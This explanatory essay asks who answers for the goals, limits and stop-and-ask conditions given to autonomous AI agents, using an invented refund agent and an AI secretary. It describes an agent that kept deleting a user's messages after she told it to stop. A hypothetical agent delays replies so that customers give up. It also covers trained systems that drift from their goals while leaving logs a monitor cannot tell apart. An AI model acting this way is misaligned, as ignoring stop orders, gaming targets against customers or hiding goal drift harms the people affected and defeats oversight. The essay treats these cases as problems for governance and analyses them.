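# Who answers for the goals, boundaries and proceed-conditions given to fully automated AI systems

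## Automated systems, the people who direct them and what it means to answer for something

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as placing orders, changing files or moving money, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to act on. When businesses give an agent a whole task, people decide what it should achieve, what it may not do and when it has to stop and ask. The agent then works through the task without anyone approving the steps. If the result is bad, the people involved may never have seen the action that caused it. A widely stated principle is that they are still accountable for the direction they gave, meaning the goals, limits and conditions they set, rather than for the steps the system took.

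No sharp line separates agents from other software. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can achieve harder goals in more varied environments, cope better with the unexpected and work with less supervision. They add that nobody specifies an agent's behaviour in advance. Direction therefore deserves its own term, because whoever directs an agent sets an aim and some limits and leaves the agent to work out how to reach the aim.

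### A refund agent

In an invented case, an online retailer gives an AI agent the 2,000 refund requests it receives each day. Management tells the agent to cut refund spending by 10% and forbids it to refuse any refund the law requires. The agent may pay up to $150 without asking anyone, provided the request matches an order on file and has a low fraud score (an estimate of how likely the claim is to be dishonest).

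The 10% cut is the goal. The ban on unlawful refusals is a boundary, which limits what the system may do while pursuing its goal. Other boundaries might bar it from certain data, tools or people. The $150 rule is a proceed-condition, a test fixed in advance that determines whether the system continues by itself or stops and hands the case to a person. A claim for a $90 kettle with a clean record passes the test, and the agent pays. An employee has to review a claim for a $400 television, or for the same kettle with a high fraud score, before the agent can pay it.

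The retailer applied its test only to payments. The agent doesn't have to stop before it refuses, so a refusal reaches the customer without any employee having read it. Managers worried about money leaving the company could easily build the system this way and not notice that they had left out a test for refusals.

A process is "fully automated" here when no person approves the individual actions between the setting of the direction and its effects. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts agents by the user's remaining role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who drives the work. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, a consultant and then an approver, whom the agent turns to only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can only read the logs and use an emergency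 switch. The refund agent operates at more than one level. An employee acts as approver for the television refund, but no one is more than an observer when the agent pays or refuses the kettle refund. Small payments and all refusals are therefore fully automated and large payments are not, though the same software handles them all.

The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, since even a very able agent may have to consult its user before every action. So somebody at the retailer chose to let refusals go out unread, or at least chose a design in which they would. The choice may have been sensible, because checking all 2,000 requests at three minutes each would take a hundred working hours a day. But the retailer could have chosen otherwise, for instance by having staff read only the refusals.

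The provider develops the system and supplies it to others. Suppose that a software company sold this one to the retailer. The deployer uses the system in its own activity, and the principal is the person or organisation for whom the system acts and who sets its direction. Here the retailer is both deployer and principal. The agent's actions also affect the customer, an outsider who had no say in its instructions.

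A system's deployer and its principal can be different parties. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that an application company builds on OpenAI's technology. The company deploys the assistant, but the customer gives it its goal when she opens a session and states her scheduling requirements. The people she wants to meet are outsiders. (Their own labels are model developer, system deployer and user, and they count OpenAI as a second deployer because it also runs the infrastructure.) In another of their examples, a user tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have made the purchases themselves, and even the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

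### One wrongly refused refund

A customer's $90 kettle stops working after a week, and the law entitles her to a refund. The agent misreads her description, classifies the fault as damage she caused, and refuses to refund her.

It is fairly easy to establish who caused the customer's loss, but that settles very little about who should answer for it. The agent's refusal caused the loss, and so, in part, did the manager who set the 10% target, the engineers who built the model and perhaps the customer's own hurried wording. Causes run back a long way, and no one is expected to explain most of them. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, a survey of the vocabulary of accountability across several disciplines, Cranefield and Oren (2026) repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick in which two strangers meet on a bus, and later marry, because a third passenger did not take the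 empty seat between them. That passenger helped bring about the marriage, but no one would call them to account for it.

Blame requires more. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze sets out the view that most analytic philosophers start from. To be responsible for something, a person must have controlled the actions that caused it and been in a position to know what they were doing. In the kettle case, the retailer's manager seems to fail both tests, because she did not make the decision and could not have predicted it. If everyone else fails them too, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The manager may still be to blame for leaving the agent running. If complaints about wrongful refusals had been reaching her for a month, she had enough knowledge and control to be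 responsible for that.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and a party can be liable without being to blame. The retailer owes the customer $90 whatever its staff knew. Goetze recalls that Helen Nissenbaum, a founding figure in computer ethics, proposed in the 1990s that software developers should be strictly liable for their products, as makers of hazardous materials can be, even where they have technically done nothing wrong. A liable party can also pay without explaining what happened. The customer who gets her $90 from a court may never learn why the agent refused her or whether it will refuse the next person.

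In that case, she lacks an answer. Angela Smith argues in *Deep Responsibility* that a person is responsible for something when she is connected to it in such a way that one could intelligibly ask her for the reasons that justify it. Hannah Tierney, in *How Can We Answer for Answerability?*, quotes a shorter formulation of Smith's from 2012, in which the responsible agent is "open, in principle, to demands for justification" for the thing in question. Because the agent need only be open to such demands "in principle", nobody has to actually ask. The person who answers may also have excellent reasons and nothing to apologise for. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) defines answering for an action as giving reasons that at least purport to justify it. "The model misclassified your description" does not meet that standard, because it explains how the refusal came about but not whether anyone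 had good grounds for arranging matters so that it could happen.

Smith's test gives one result for the refusal and another for the manager's direction of the agent. It would be odd to ask her, "Why did you refuse my refund?", since she never saw the request. But it would be reasonable to ask, "Why did you give the agent a savings target and let it refuse people with nobody checking?" Answerability theories, in the summary that Cranefield and Oren quote, tie responsibility to a person's capacity for evaluative judgement. The manager exercised judgement in directing the agent, and she weighed, or should have weighed, the savings against the risk of wrongful refusals. She is therefore straightforwardly answerable for that direction. Whether she is also answerable for the single refusal is harder to settle. Some philosophers invoke strict answerability, which requires no fault and rests on the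 person's earlier opportunity to take precautions.

Goetze uses parenthood to show how someone can owe an answer without being to blame. When a small child breaks something, we do not blame the parent as we would if the parent had broken it, but we expect the parent to apologise, explain and put things right. Goetze thinks that developers and deployers have a similar relationship to their systems and should "take responsibility" in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because the retailer has a kind of control that no parent has. It picked its agent, wrote the agent's limits and can switch it off, which strengthens the case that the retailer should answer for what the agent does.

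### Accountability as a relation

"Accountability" has the least settled meaning of these terms. Cranefield and Oren cite a review that found 113 distinct conceptions of it in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations. The most useful definition is a narrow one from the study of public administration. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), wanted to establish whether European officials were accountable at all, so he needed a definition that would let him tell when accountability was absent. He defines it as a relation between two parties, which he calls the actor and the forum. The actor owes the forum an explanation and a defence of what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and consequences for the actor may follow. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior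 or a journalist.

Account-giving usually has three stages. Suppose the customer with the kettle goes to a small-claims court. The retailer must first inform the court about its conduct by producing the log and the instructions the agent had. Next, the court can question both the information and the conduct, and may ask why a company under a legal duty to refund had no check on refusals. Finally, the court judges, and it can order payment. Bovens's definition requires that consequences be possible, but not that the forum ever impose them. He argues that without that possibility the actor is merely volunteering information.

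If the customer stays at home and writes to the retailer instead, she is a much weaker forum. She can ask for reasons and form a judgement, but the retailer has no particular obligation to explain itself, and she can do little to punish it beyond writing a bad review and shopping elsewhere. Bovens has similar doubts about interest groups and panels of clients, which often lack any power to judge or sanction. The manager is answerable because she is open to a legitimate demand for her reasons, whether or not anyone has the standing and power to press it, but she is accountable only if someone does.

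Transparency and control are easy to mistake for accountability. A retailer that published its refusal rate every month would be transparent, but publication alone does not ensure that anyone examines the figures and demands an explanation. An off-switch, a spending cap and a ban on unlawful refusals all direct what the agent does. Bovens would class them as means of control because none of them obliges anyone to justify anything. The ban becomes a matter of accountability once somebody has to defend it to a forum or explain why it failed.

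Bovens also allows the actor to be an organisation. The court can hold the retailer to account for the collective outcome without first working out which employee did what, which suits a case where no employee refused the kettle. Bovens also observes that each party in the middle of a chain of delegation is an actor towards those above and a forum for those below. A minister, for example, answers to parliament, and civil servants answer to the minister. Similarly, the retailer answers to the court and can demand an account from its own managers or from the company that sold it the software.

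It is less clear whether the software itself could also be answerable. Goetze finds it pointless to blame a computer, and notes that a system can respond only to the kinds of input its makers designed it to process. Cranefield and Oren think that software agents could nonetheless take part in accountability processes, and illustrate how with an imagined earthquake relief operation. A delivery robot arrives hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. When the human operator asks it to account for the delay, the robot reports that it encountered an obstacle missing from its map. The operator asks why it did not request a fresh aerial survey. The robot answers that a rule allowed such requests only for high-priority missions whose maps were at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator then lowers the minimum map age to one hour.

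The robot does well at the first stage and tolerably at the second. The rule about old maps is in effect a proceed-condition, and under questioning the robot could report that it had followed the rule but not why a day was the right figure. Any justification had to come from whoever chose the figure. Later in the same story, several drones break down because the operator had postponed their maintenance. This time the operator's supervisor asks the questions and finds that the operator never consulted a technician. The scenario is fiction and proves nothing about real systems, but it suggests that a machine could account for its steps and a person would still have to defend the direction it was given.

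### The principle and its history

In the retailer's case, the principle means that whoever set the savings target, the ban and the $150 rule stays accountable for them, even though nobody at the company took part in handling the kettle. People often trace the idea to a sheet of paper supposedly from an internal IBM training course in 1979. Its first sentence is "A computer can never be held accountable," and its second is that a computer must therefore never make a management decision.

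In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) says he believes the image of the slide first appeared online in February 2017, when a Twitter user posted it. The sheet had turned up among a father's work papers, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archivist searched the collection several times and found nothing, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The slide's date and source therefore rest on one person's word. Its argument doesn't depend on them, but its conclusion differs from that of the modern principle. The slide's argument is that computers must not make management decisions because they cannot be held accountable. If settling a refund claim counts as a management decision, the retailer breaks that rule every time the agent pays or refuses a claim on its own. The modern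 principle accepts that computers cannot be held accountable, but it allows people to delegate decisions to them and holds those people accountable.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) give that permission explicitly. The list of 23 principles came out of a conference in California, and more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed it. Under Principle 16, on human control, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" in order to accomplish objectives that people have chosen. This covers what the retailer's managers did when they set a goal and decided what to hand over, but it does not mention accountability. Principle 9 comes closest, making designers and builders "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems, with a responsibility to shape those implications. That would cover the software company but not the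 retailer, which neither designed nor built anything. Principle 7 adds that where a system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. Any forum would need that information, but the principle does not require anyone to justify their conduct.

Even principle 16 is less clear than it looks. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), an article the institute published about this principle, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene asks what would violate it, since every decision an AI system makes is one that some human in some sense delegated. He reads it as requiring that the delegation be deliberate. Someone controlling a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands, but has decided to be comfortable with the machine choosing. Greene expects trouble once systems behave in open-ended ways, because an instruction to solve a problem rests on unstated assumptions, such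 as that the system won't break the law or spend all the company's money. The philosopher Patrick Lin, also interviewed by Conn, draws an inference that runs against the principle altogether, that without human control it could be unclear who is responsible.

All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, though it does not bind them, as Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reported at the time. The Recommendation accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI systems because the systems work better. It says that humans still decide whether to cede control in limited contexts, and that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". States should make sure that they can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of a system's life, to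 physical persons or existing legal entities. The word "existing" appears to rule out making the software a new legal person.

The Recommendation goes further than the principle in one respect, because it asks for a responsible party behind every decision based in any way on an AI system, not only behind the instructions. It also keeps part of the slide's prohibition, saying that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to machines. It is much vaguer about who answers for what. It says responsibility should fall on those involved "corresponding to their role", but gives no method for weighing the retailer's role against the software company's. It also offers no argument that would persuade someone who thinks responsibility requires control.

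Shavit and colleagues argue from incentives. They want at least one "human entity", which can be a corporation, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes, so that someone always has a reason to take precautions. This is a sound reason for making somebody pay, but it gives the customer less than Smith or Bovens would, because a retailer that promptly refunded her $90 without explanation would leave no uncompensated harm.

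## Goals and boundaries as commitments

Suppose the refund agent's configuration caps unapproved payments at $150 and makes the software wait five seconds before retrying a failed bank transfer. The two settings are technically alike: somebody typed both numbers, and an engineer could change either in a minute. But a customer or a court might well ask why the cap is $150, while hardly anyone will ask about the five seconds. The cap determines which claims an employee reviews and how much the retailer is willing to lose to dishonest ones. That makes it a normative commitment, a standing decision about what to pursue, what to forbid or when to proceed, for which others can demand reasons from whoever made it. If the bank charged customers for slow transfers, somebody would have to defend the five-second wait as well.

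Such a commitment binds both the system and the person who made it. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), the instructions are the conditions the agent acts under. For the person who gave them, they are a standard that she checks the agent's record against and that others may hold her to. The commitment binds them differently. If the agent pays out $400 on its own, it has malfunctioned and an engineer should fix it. If the manager declares after a bad month that nobody meant the ban on unlawful refusals, she has gone back on her commitment, and customers can object.

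Writing an instruction down doesn't make the system follow it. Training can dispose the model to act on the instruction, which Baum and colleagues call alignment. Engineers can also build a restriction into the agent, for instance by giving it no tool for paying more than $150, or put the restriction outside it, so that the payment system rejects larger transfers. Baum and colleagues treat these methods as complementary. If none of them works, the retailer has only stated an intention, and the manager has committed herself to something she has no means of delivering.

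Companies have long given people goals and limits and judged the results afterwards. A new employee on the refunds team also learns much that nobody wrote down, through training, colleagues and asking questions. If she starts to misread the policy, her manager can talk to her and find out whether she understands its purpose. Baum and colleagues argue that none of these methods works reliably with an AI agent, so its instructions have to spell out what a human employee would pick up.

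### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues use the term "normative agenda" for a written, revisable statement with four kinds of content. Purposes are what the agent should pursue, ranked in case they conflict. Boundaries are the limits it must keep to. Considerations are the values, commitments and norms it should weigh when no rule settles a case. Escalation triggers are the conditions under which it hands control back to a person. These kinds overlap, and Baum and colleagues expect any serious agenda to contain all four.

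The retailer's original direction had a purpose, a boundary and a trigger, but no considerations. A fuller agenda for the refund agent might read as follows.

- Purposes: Settle each refund request correctly and within two days. Reduce refund spending by 10% by catching dishonest claims and duplicate payments. Where the two conflict, settling the request correctly comes first.
- Boundaries: Never refuse a refund that the law requires, and never offer store credit in its place. Use only the order record, the customer's messages and the fraud score.
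- Considerations: A hurried or clumsy description is not evidence of dishonesty. A fault in the first weeks usually points to the product. The savings target is not a reason to doubt anyone's claim.
- Escalation triggers: Pay up to $150 if the request matches an order and has a low fraud score, and pass all other payments to an employee. Pass on any refusal that depends on an ambiguous description.

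The original target didn't specify how the agent should make the saving, and refusing more people was an easy way to do it. This version rules that out, at least in its wording. It would also have sent the decision on the $90 kettle to an employee, because the customer's description fitted both a fault and damage. But that would only have happened if the agent had noticed the ambiguity, and a system that misreads a description may well do so with high confidence.

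Once the manager has written in the agenda that correct decisions come before savings, a customer's lawyer can quote the sentence back to her, and she can no longer claim that the balance between the two was left to the software. Some companies may prefer vague instructions for this reason.

Much of the agenda comes from the roles people already hold. A seller, for example, owes lawful refunds whether or not anyone writes that down. Roles can also conflict. The manager owes her employer savings and her customers fair treatment, and the agenda has to establish which takes priority. Baum and colleagues developed their account for a single person directing her own agents, and they say extending it to an institution would take further work. In a company, the finance department may have written the first entry and the lawyers the second, so it is less clear whose commitment the whole document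 represents.

### Meaningful human control

An agenda directs a system only if the system's behaviour depends on it. The most developed account of that dependence comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Its starting point is that a person can be present and still control very little, as when someone presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

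A system tracks a person's reasons if its behavior would change with those reasons and with the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. They illustrate a failure to track reasons with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. A refund agent could fail in the same way if most dishonest claims arrived at night and it learned to refuse night-time claims. Its results might look good for months, but it would wrongly refuse honest night-shift workers once they started asking for refunds.

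No system tracks perfectly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must set a reliability threshold to suit the purpose. An agent could misread one kettle case among 2,000 requests and still generally track the ban on unlawful refusals. If it misread one genuine fault in five, it would not be tracking the ban reliably.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a system can be under meaningful control while serving bad reasons. In their view, a commander who uses a weapon for military advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war, has made a deliberate attack and is culpable for it. Baum and colleagues also require the system to track reasons that actually apply to the person in her position, such as a duty of confidentiality, whether or not she cares about them. If a retailer wanted to wear its customers down and its agent did so, the retailer would have control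 on the first view but not on the second. The first view is more useful for deciding who has to answer, since it would be perverse if a company could plead loss of control because its aims were bad. The second is more useful for judging whether the direction given to the system was good.

The stricter view also has difficulty with reasons that everyone shares. If everyone has reason to promote honesty towards customers, then an agent that tracks this reason isn't tracking the retailer's reasons in particular, and tracking no longer helps to identify who should answer. Baum and colleagues reply that such reasons enter the agenda through roles, so honesty towards these customers is this seller's responsibility, whatever its ultimate moral basis.

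Tracing is a condition on the people involved rather than the machine. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. A system satisfies the condition only if at least one person involved in designing or using it is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

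The two kinds of understanding can easily end up with different people. In the military case, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the retailer, the software company's engineers might know that the agent struggles with garbled descriptions, and the manager might know that she will have to face the complaints, without anyone knowing both. Someone would have to tell her about the weakness early enough for her to act on it, because naming her as the responsible person wouldn't give her that knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards.

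### The secretary and the neglected students

A system can track some of a person's reasons and miss others. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) place reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on behaviour. Proximal reasons are narrow and close to the action, like an intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more remote and general, like a plan to get home safely. Values and laws are further along the scale. Distal reasons explain an action only through more proximal ones. For example, a driver turns right because she means to leave the motorway, and she means to leave it because she is going home.

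Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the distinction to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car served the driver's proximal intentions well enough, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also had a distal intention, to arrive alive. A car designed around that intention could have slowed down and pulled over after he failed to respond to repeated warnings. The Tesla had no such response, so the system did not serve his distal intention once he stopped acting on it himself.

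An agent that acts all day can build up the same failure gradually, without a crash. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose AI secretary sorts her messages, drafts replies and arranges meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. It declines some requests, and each refusal is reasonable on its own, because the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. But students tend to ask at short notice, and their requests compete with long-standing arrangements with journalists and collaborators, so over the week the refusals fall mainly on students who need supervision.

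Invented figures show how this could escape notice. Suppose the secretary declines 12 of 40 requests, which sounds reasonable for a busy professor. If ten of the requests came from students and it declined eight of those, it declined 80% of student requests and about 13% of the rest. The professor could have approved each refusal without seeing the problem, and the weekly total would not have revealed it either. The agent broke no boundary, because nobody had forbidden it to decline a student.

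The missing reason was the supervisor's commitment to mentoring. This is a distal reason, meaning that it applies to the whole pattern of meetings and rarely decides a single one. Baum and colleagues therefore want the person in charge to supply such reasons in advance, inspect the pattern of results, and revise the agenda accordingly. In their account, inspection shows her commitments that she already held but had not written down. Their appeal to roles helps answer the objection that she acquired the commitment only on seeing an embarrassing result. As a supervisor, she owed her students time before the secretary declined anyone, and the students could have told her so.

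### Reasons with exceptions

Fixing this with a rule that the secretary must never decline a student would let a student who wants a third meeting in one week about font sizes displace a funder with a deadline. The professor can add an exception for trivial requests, but she then needs a way to recognise when a request that looks trivial comes from a student about to drop out.

Baum and colleagues think this is a permanent feature of practical reasoning. New information can overturn a conclusion about what to do, whereas a new premise in a mathematical proof never removes a conclusion that the earlier premises supported. Their professor may let the secretary turn down unsolicited media requests, but that permission lapses if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator, even though the original permission was sound. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic.

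The same fact can even support opposite conclusions in different cases. A customer's third refund claim in a month makes fraud more likely if the claims are for unrelated expensive goods, but if all three are for the same model of kettle, including two replacements, it suggests that the retailer has a bad batch. Baum and colleagues adopt the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that whether a fact counts for or against a conclusion generally depends on what else is true. If he is right, no finite list of rules could state in advance what every combination of facts requires.

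That is a contested position in moral philosophy, and they adopt it only as a working assumption. They concede that it would fail in any field where years of revision led to a stable set of general rules. The case against complete rule lists needs only the weaker claim that the retailer's manager doesn't have a finished list today, when the agent starts work, even if philosophers eventually conclude that one exists.

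Rules are still useful. Anyone can check whether a payment exceeded $150, but it is much harder to show that an agent gave too little weight to a consideration. Considerations are also harder for software to apply. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which language models did well on ready-made ethical cases but struggled to separate the morally relevant facts from noise, which a refund agent would also have to do. They conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk system if it cannot act on an agenda of reasons. A retailer unwilling to wait could rely more on hard limits and have employees read more of the cases.

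### Where direction ends

The professor and the manager both gave directions and left the steps to a machine. The principle that people answer for direction requires distinguishing directions from steps, which is hard in some cases.

Agents often set goals of their own. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that a driverless taxi would be useless if the rider had to specify every action on the way, so people supply an end goal and constraints, and the system forms the sub-goals. Suppose the refund agent, under its original instructions with no deadline, finds that customers who wait nine days for a reply often give up, and starts delaying replies to save money. The delay affects thousands of people and looks like a company policy, but nobody at the company chose it, and it is part of the agent's execution of the target the manager set. It is fair to ask her why she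 set that target without limiting how the agent could meet it. Once she has seen the delays in the logs and left them alone, she has to defend them as her own. Even a very general goal can therefore be part of execution, until a person sets it or knowingly lets it stand.

A system may also stop pursuing the goal it was given. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which trained systems kept their navigation skills in a changed environment but pursued something that had only coincided with the reward during training. The system's own records may not show such a change. Li and colleagues show that if two runs leave identical records and only one has kept to its goal, a monitor that reads nothing else must give both the same verdict, and so gets one of them wrong. "Damaged by customer" could appear in the log of an agent that applies the law honestly and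 in the log of one that has come to refuse people who seem unlikely to complain. A manager who reads only the log may not know which agent she has. To find out, somebody has to examine some returned kettles.

Chai and Railton also note that, "for now", people mostly set the end goals. Animals and humans revise their own end goals, and the idea of agency doesn't require goals to come from outside the agent. If the retailer deployed an agent that was free to rewrite its own end goals, the decision to allow this would be almost the only direction people still gave it. Li and colleagues would reserve such revisions for the person or institution with authority over the goal.

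The reverse difficulty arises with a passenger in a driverless taxi, who sets the goal and almost nothing else. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that people who take a train or a taxi plan to reach a place without committing to a route or a speed. If the taxi hits a cyclist, it makes no sense to ask the passenger to justify her destination. Her choice was harmless, and she could not judge how well the car detects cyclists. The company that runs the taxi chose where and when it may drive, and traffic law set further boundaries. So setting a goal makes someone answerable for that goal, but not automatically for the limits under which a machine pursues it. If she had been able to order the car to ignore the speed limit, and had done so, she would have given direction on that point too.

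The refund manager set a goal of 10% lower spending and left the software to meet it, much as a passenger names a destination and leaves the driving to someone else. But she or her colleagues also wrote the limits, decided which cases employees would see, and could read the results every week. Her position would be closer to a passenger's if the software company had sold the retailer a sealed product whose only setting was the savings target. Even then, the retailer would have chosen to use it on its customers.

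Now suppose that an AI system drafts the whole refund agenda, including the 10% and the $150, and the manager signs it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on a random procedure, must accept that others will hold her accountable for the outcome, and cannot blame the coin. By the same reasoning, a manager who signs the draft adopts its goals, and so directs the system even without having thought of them. Saying "the model suggested 10%" doesn't explain to a customer why 10% was a defensible target.

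The comparison has a weakness, because everyone understands a coin, but the draft may rest on loss figures that the manager has never seen or that were invented. Li and colleagues mention a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The fabrication came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media, since readers cannot tell a false quotation from a real one by looking only at the report. Li and colleagues hold that whoever signs off on a system needs the evidence, the time and the power to act. A manager who gets forty pages at five o'clock, with the launch fixed for the next morning, has none of these. She can still be asked why she signed, but her signature is poor evidence that anyone understood the direction, and whoever arranged the signing in that way should have to explain it too. Baum and colleagues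 similarly worry that organisations will respond to their own proposal by producing agendas and inspection records just for show.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that "people still set our research priorities", and that they choose which ideas and findings deserve more work and when to expand, halt or release a system. Fortune (2026) reported this as OpenAI stressing that humans remain in charge, which is a broader claim than the statement itself. Setting priorities and deciding whether to go ahead are both direction in the sense used here. Judging results is a less clear case, because a researcher who picks the more promising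 of two experiments is also setting the goal for the next one.

OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text. This is weak evidence about who sets the priorities, because the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. An agent can recommend one line of research over another in a few words, and a team might then spend a month on it. A person can keep the final decision and still be choosing among options that an agent selected, based on an analysis that an agent wrote. To establish who sets the priorities, it would help to know how often researchers reject what the agents propose, and why.

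Other figures suggest that people were doing more than setting priorities. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those who steered the agents during the work can be asked about their interventions too. If interventions become rarer, the staff will have less to answer for in the execution, and more will depend on the priorities they set at the start.

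OpenAI also described the effect of a limit imposed by people. In August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, the company required staff to run it only in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. The human decision had a quick practical effect, but most of the computing power moved to work that the limit did not cover.

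## Conditions under which a system may proceed without asking

An employee can review each of the refund agent's payments before it goes out, or the manager can use a proceed-condition to decide in advance which payments need no review. An employee who approves a $90 refund for a kettle can see the claim. The manager who wrote the $150 rule approved that refund months earlier, along with every other small claim that matches an order and has a low fraud score, without seeing any of them.

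It therefore makes sense to ask the employee why she let that payment through, while the manager has to explain why payments of that kind could go through unread and how many bad ones she expected.

An agent may also ignore a condition, just as it may ignore any other instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

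### Approving every step

A company that distrusts such rules can have a person approve everything. At the retailer, that would take up the hundred working hours a day that the agent was supposed to save. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that if the professor properly reviews every item from her AI secretary, she is doing her own correspondence again. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. One complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

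Extra staff would solve the problem of time, but people also check less well when checking is all they do. Bainbridge (1983) explains part of the reason in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants. She cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken.

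Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the computer takes account of more factors than she can, and does so faster, she cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She also loses the practice she would need to take over, which she has to do when something unusual has gone wrong.

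Unlike a plant operator, a refund reviewer receives requests constantly and has to click on each one. Recent evidence suggests that repetition also makes people less attentive. After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could pick more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures are probably worse.

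Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports observed behavior rather than self-reports. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most of the requests may be harmless. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment, and showed each of them one prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through the session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

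Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers were not risking their own code, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even so, a reviewer who stops one dangerous command in seven is a weak safeguard, and an employee's approval is poor evidence that anyone judged the case.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of those rejections may only be requests for small changes. Still, people seem to judge the agent's plans more carefully than each command it runs, which is a practical reason to focus their attention on its overall direction.

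*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and some users switch it on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. Approving "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it authorises whatever code the script contains. Anthropic found that many of its users had written standing rules that let through anything run with Python. Such a rule is a proceed-condition that allows almost everything, though its author may not realise it.

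Reading only the totals avoids the fatigue but reveals problems too late. In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the secretary forwards an unpublished manuscript to a correspondent who has a good reason to see it. After half a dozen such messages, each with a good reason, confidential work is circulating far more widely than the professor would accept. She would learn this from a monthly summary, but she couldn't get the manuscripts back.

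Totals can also look healthy because the system is compensating for a fault. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, so nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. Suppose dishonest claims double over a season, and the refund agent still meets its original savings target by refusing more claims from all customers, honest or not. The manager's weekly spending figure doesn't change, so she has no reason to look further.

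### What each trigger commits its author to

The conditions for handing a case to a person therefore have to pick out the cases that most need one. Baum and colleagues list uncertainty, novelty, high stakes and drift over many actions as possible triggers, and Li and colleagues want a check before any seriously irreversible action. The rules below are invented for the refund agent.

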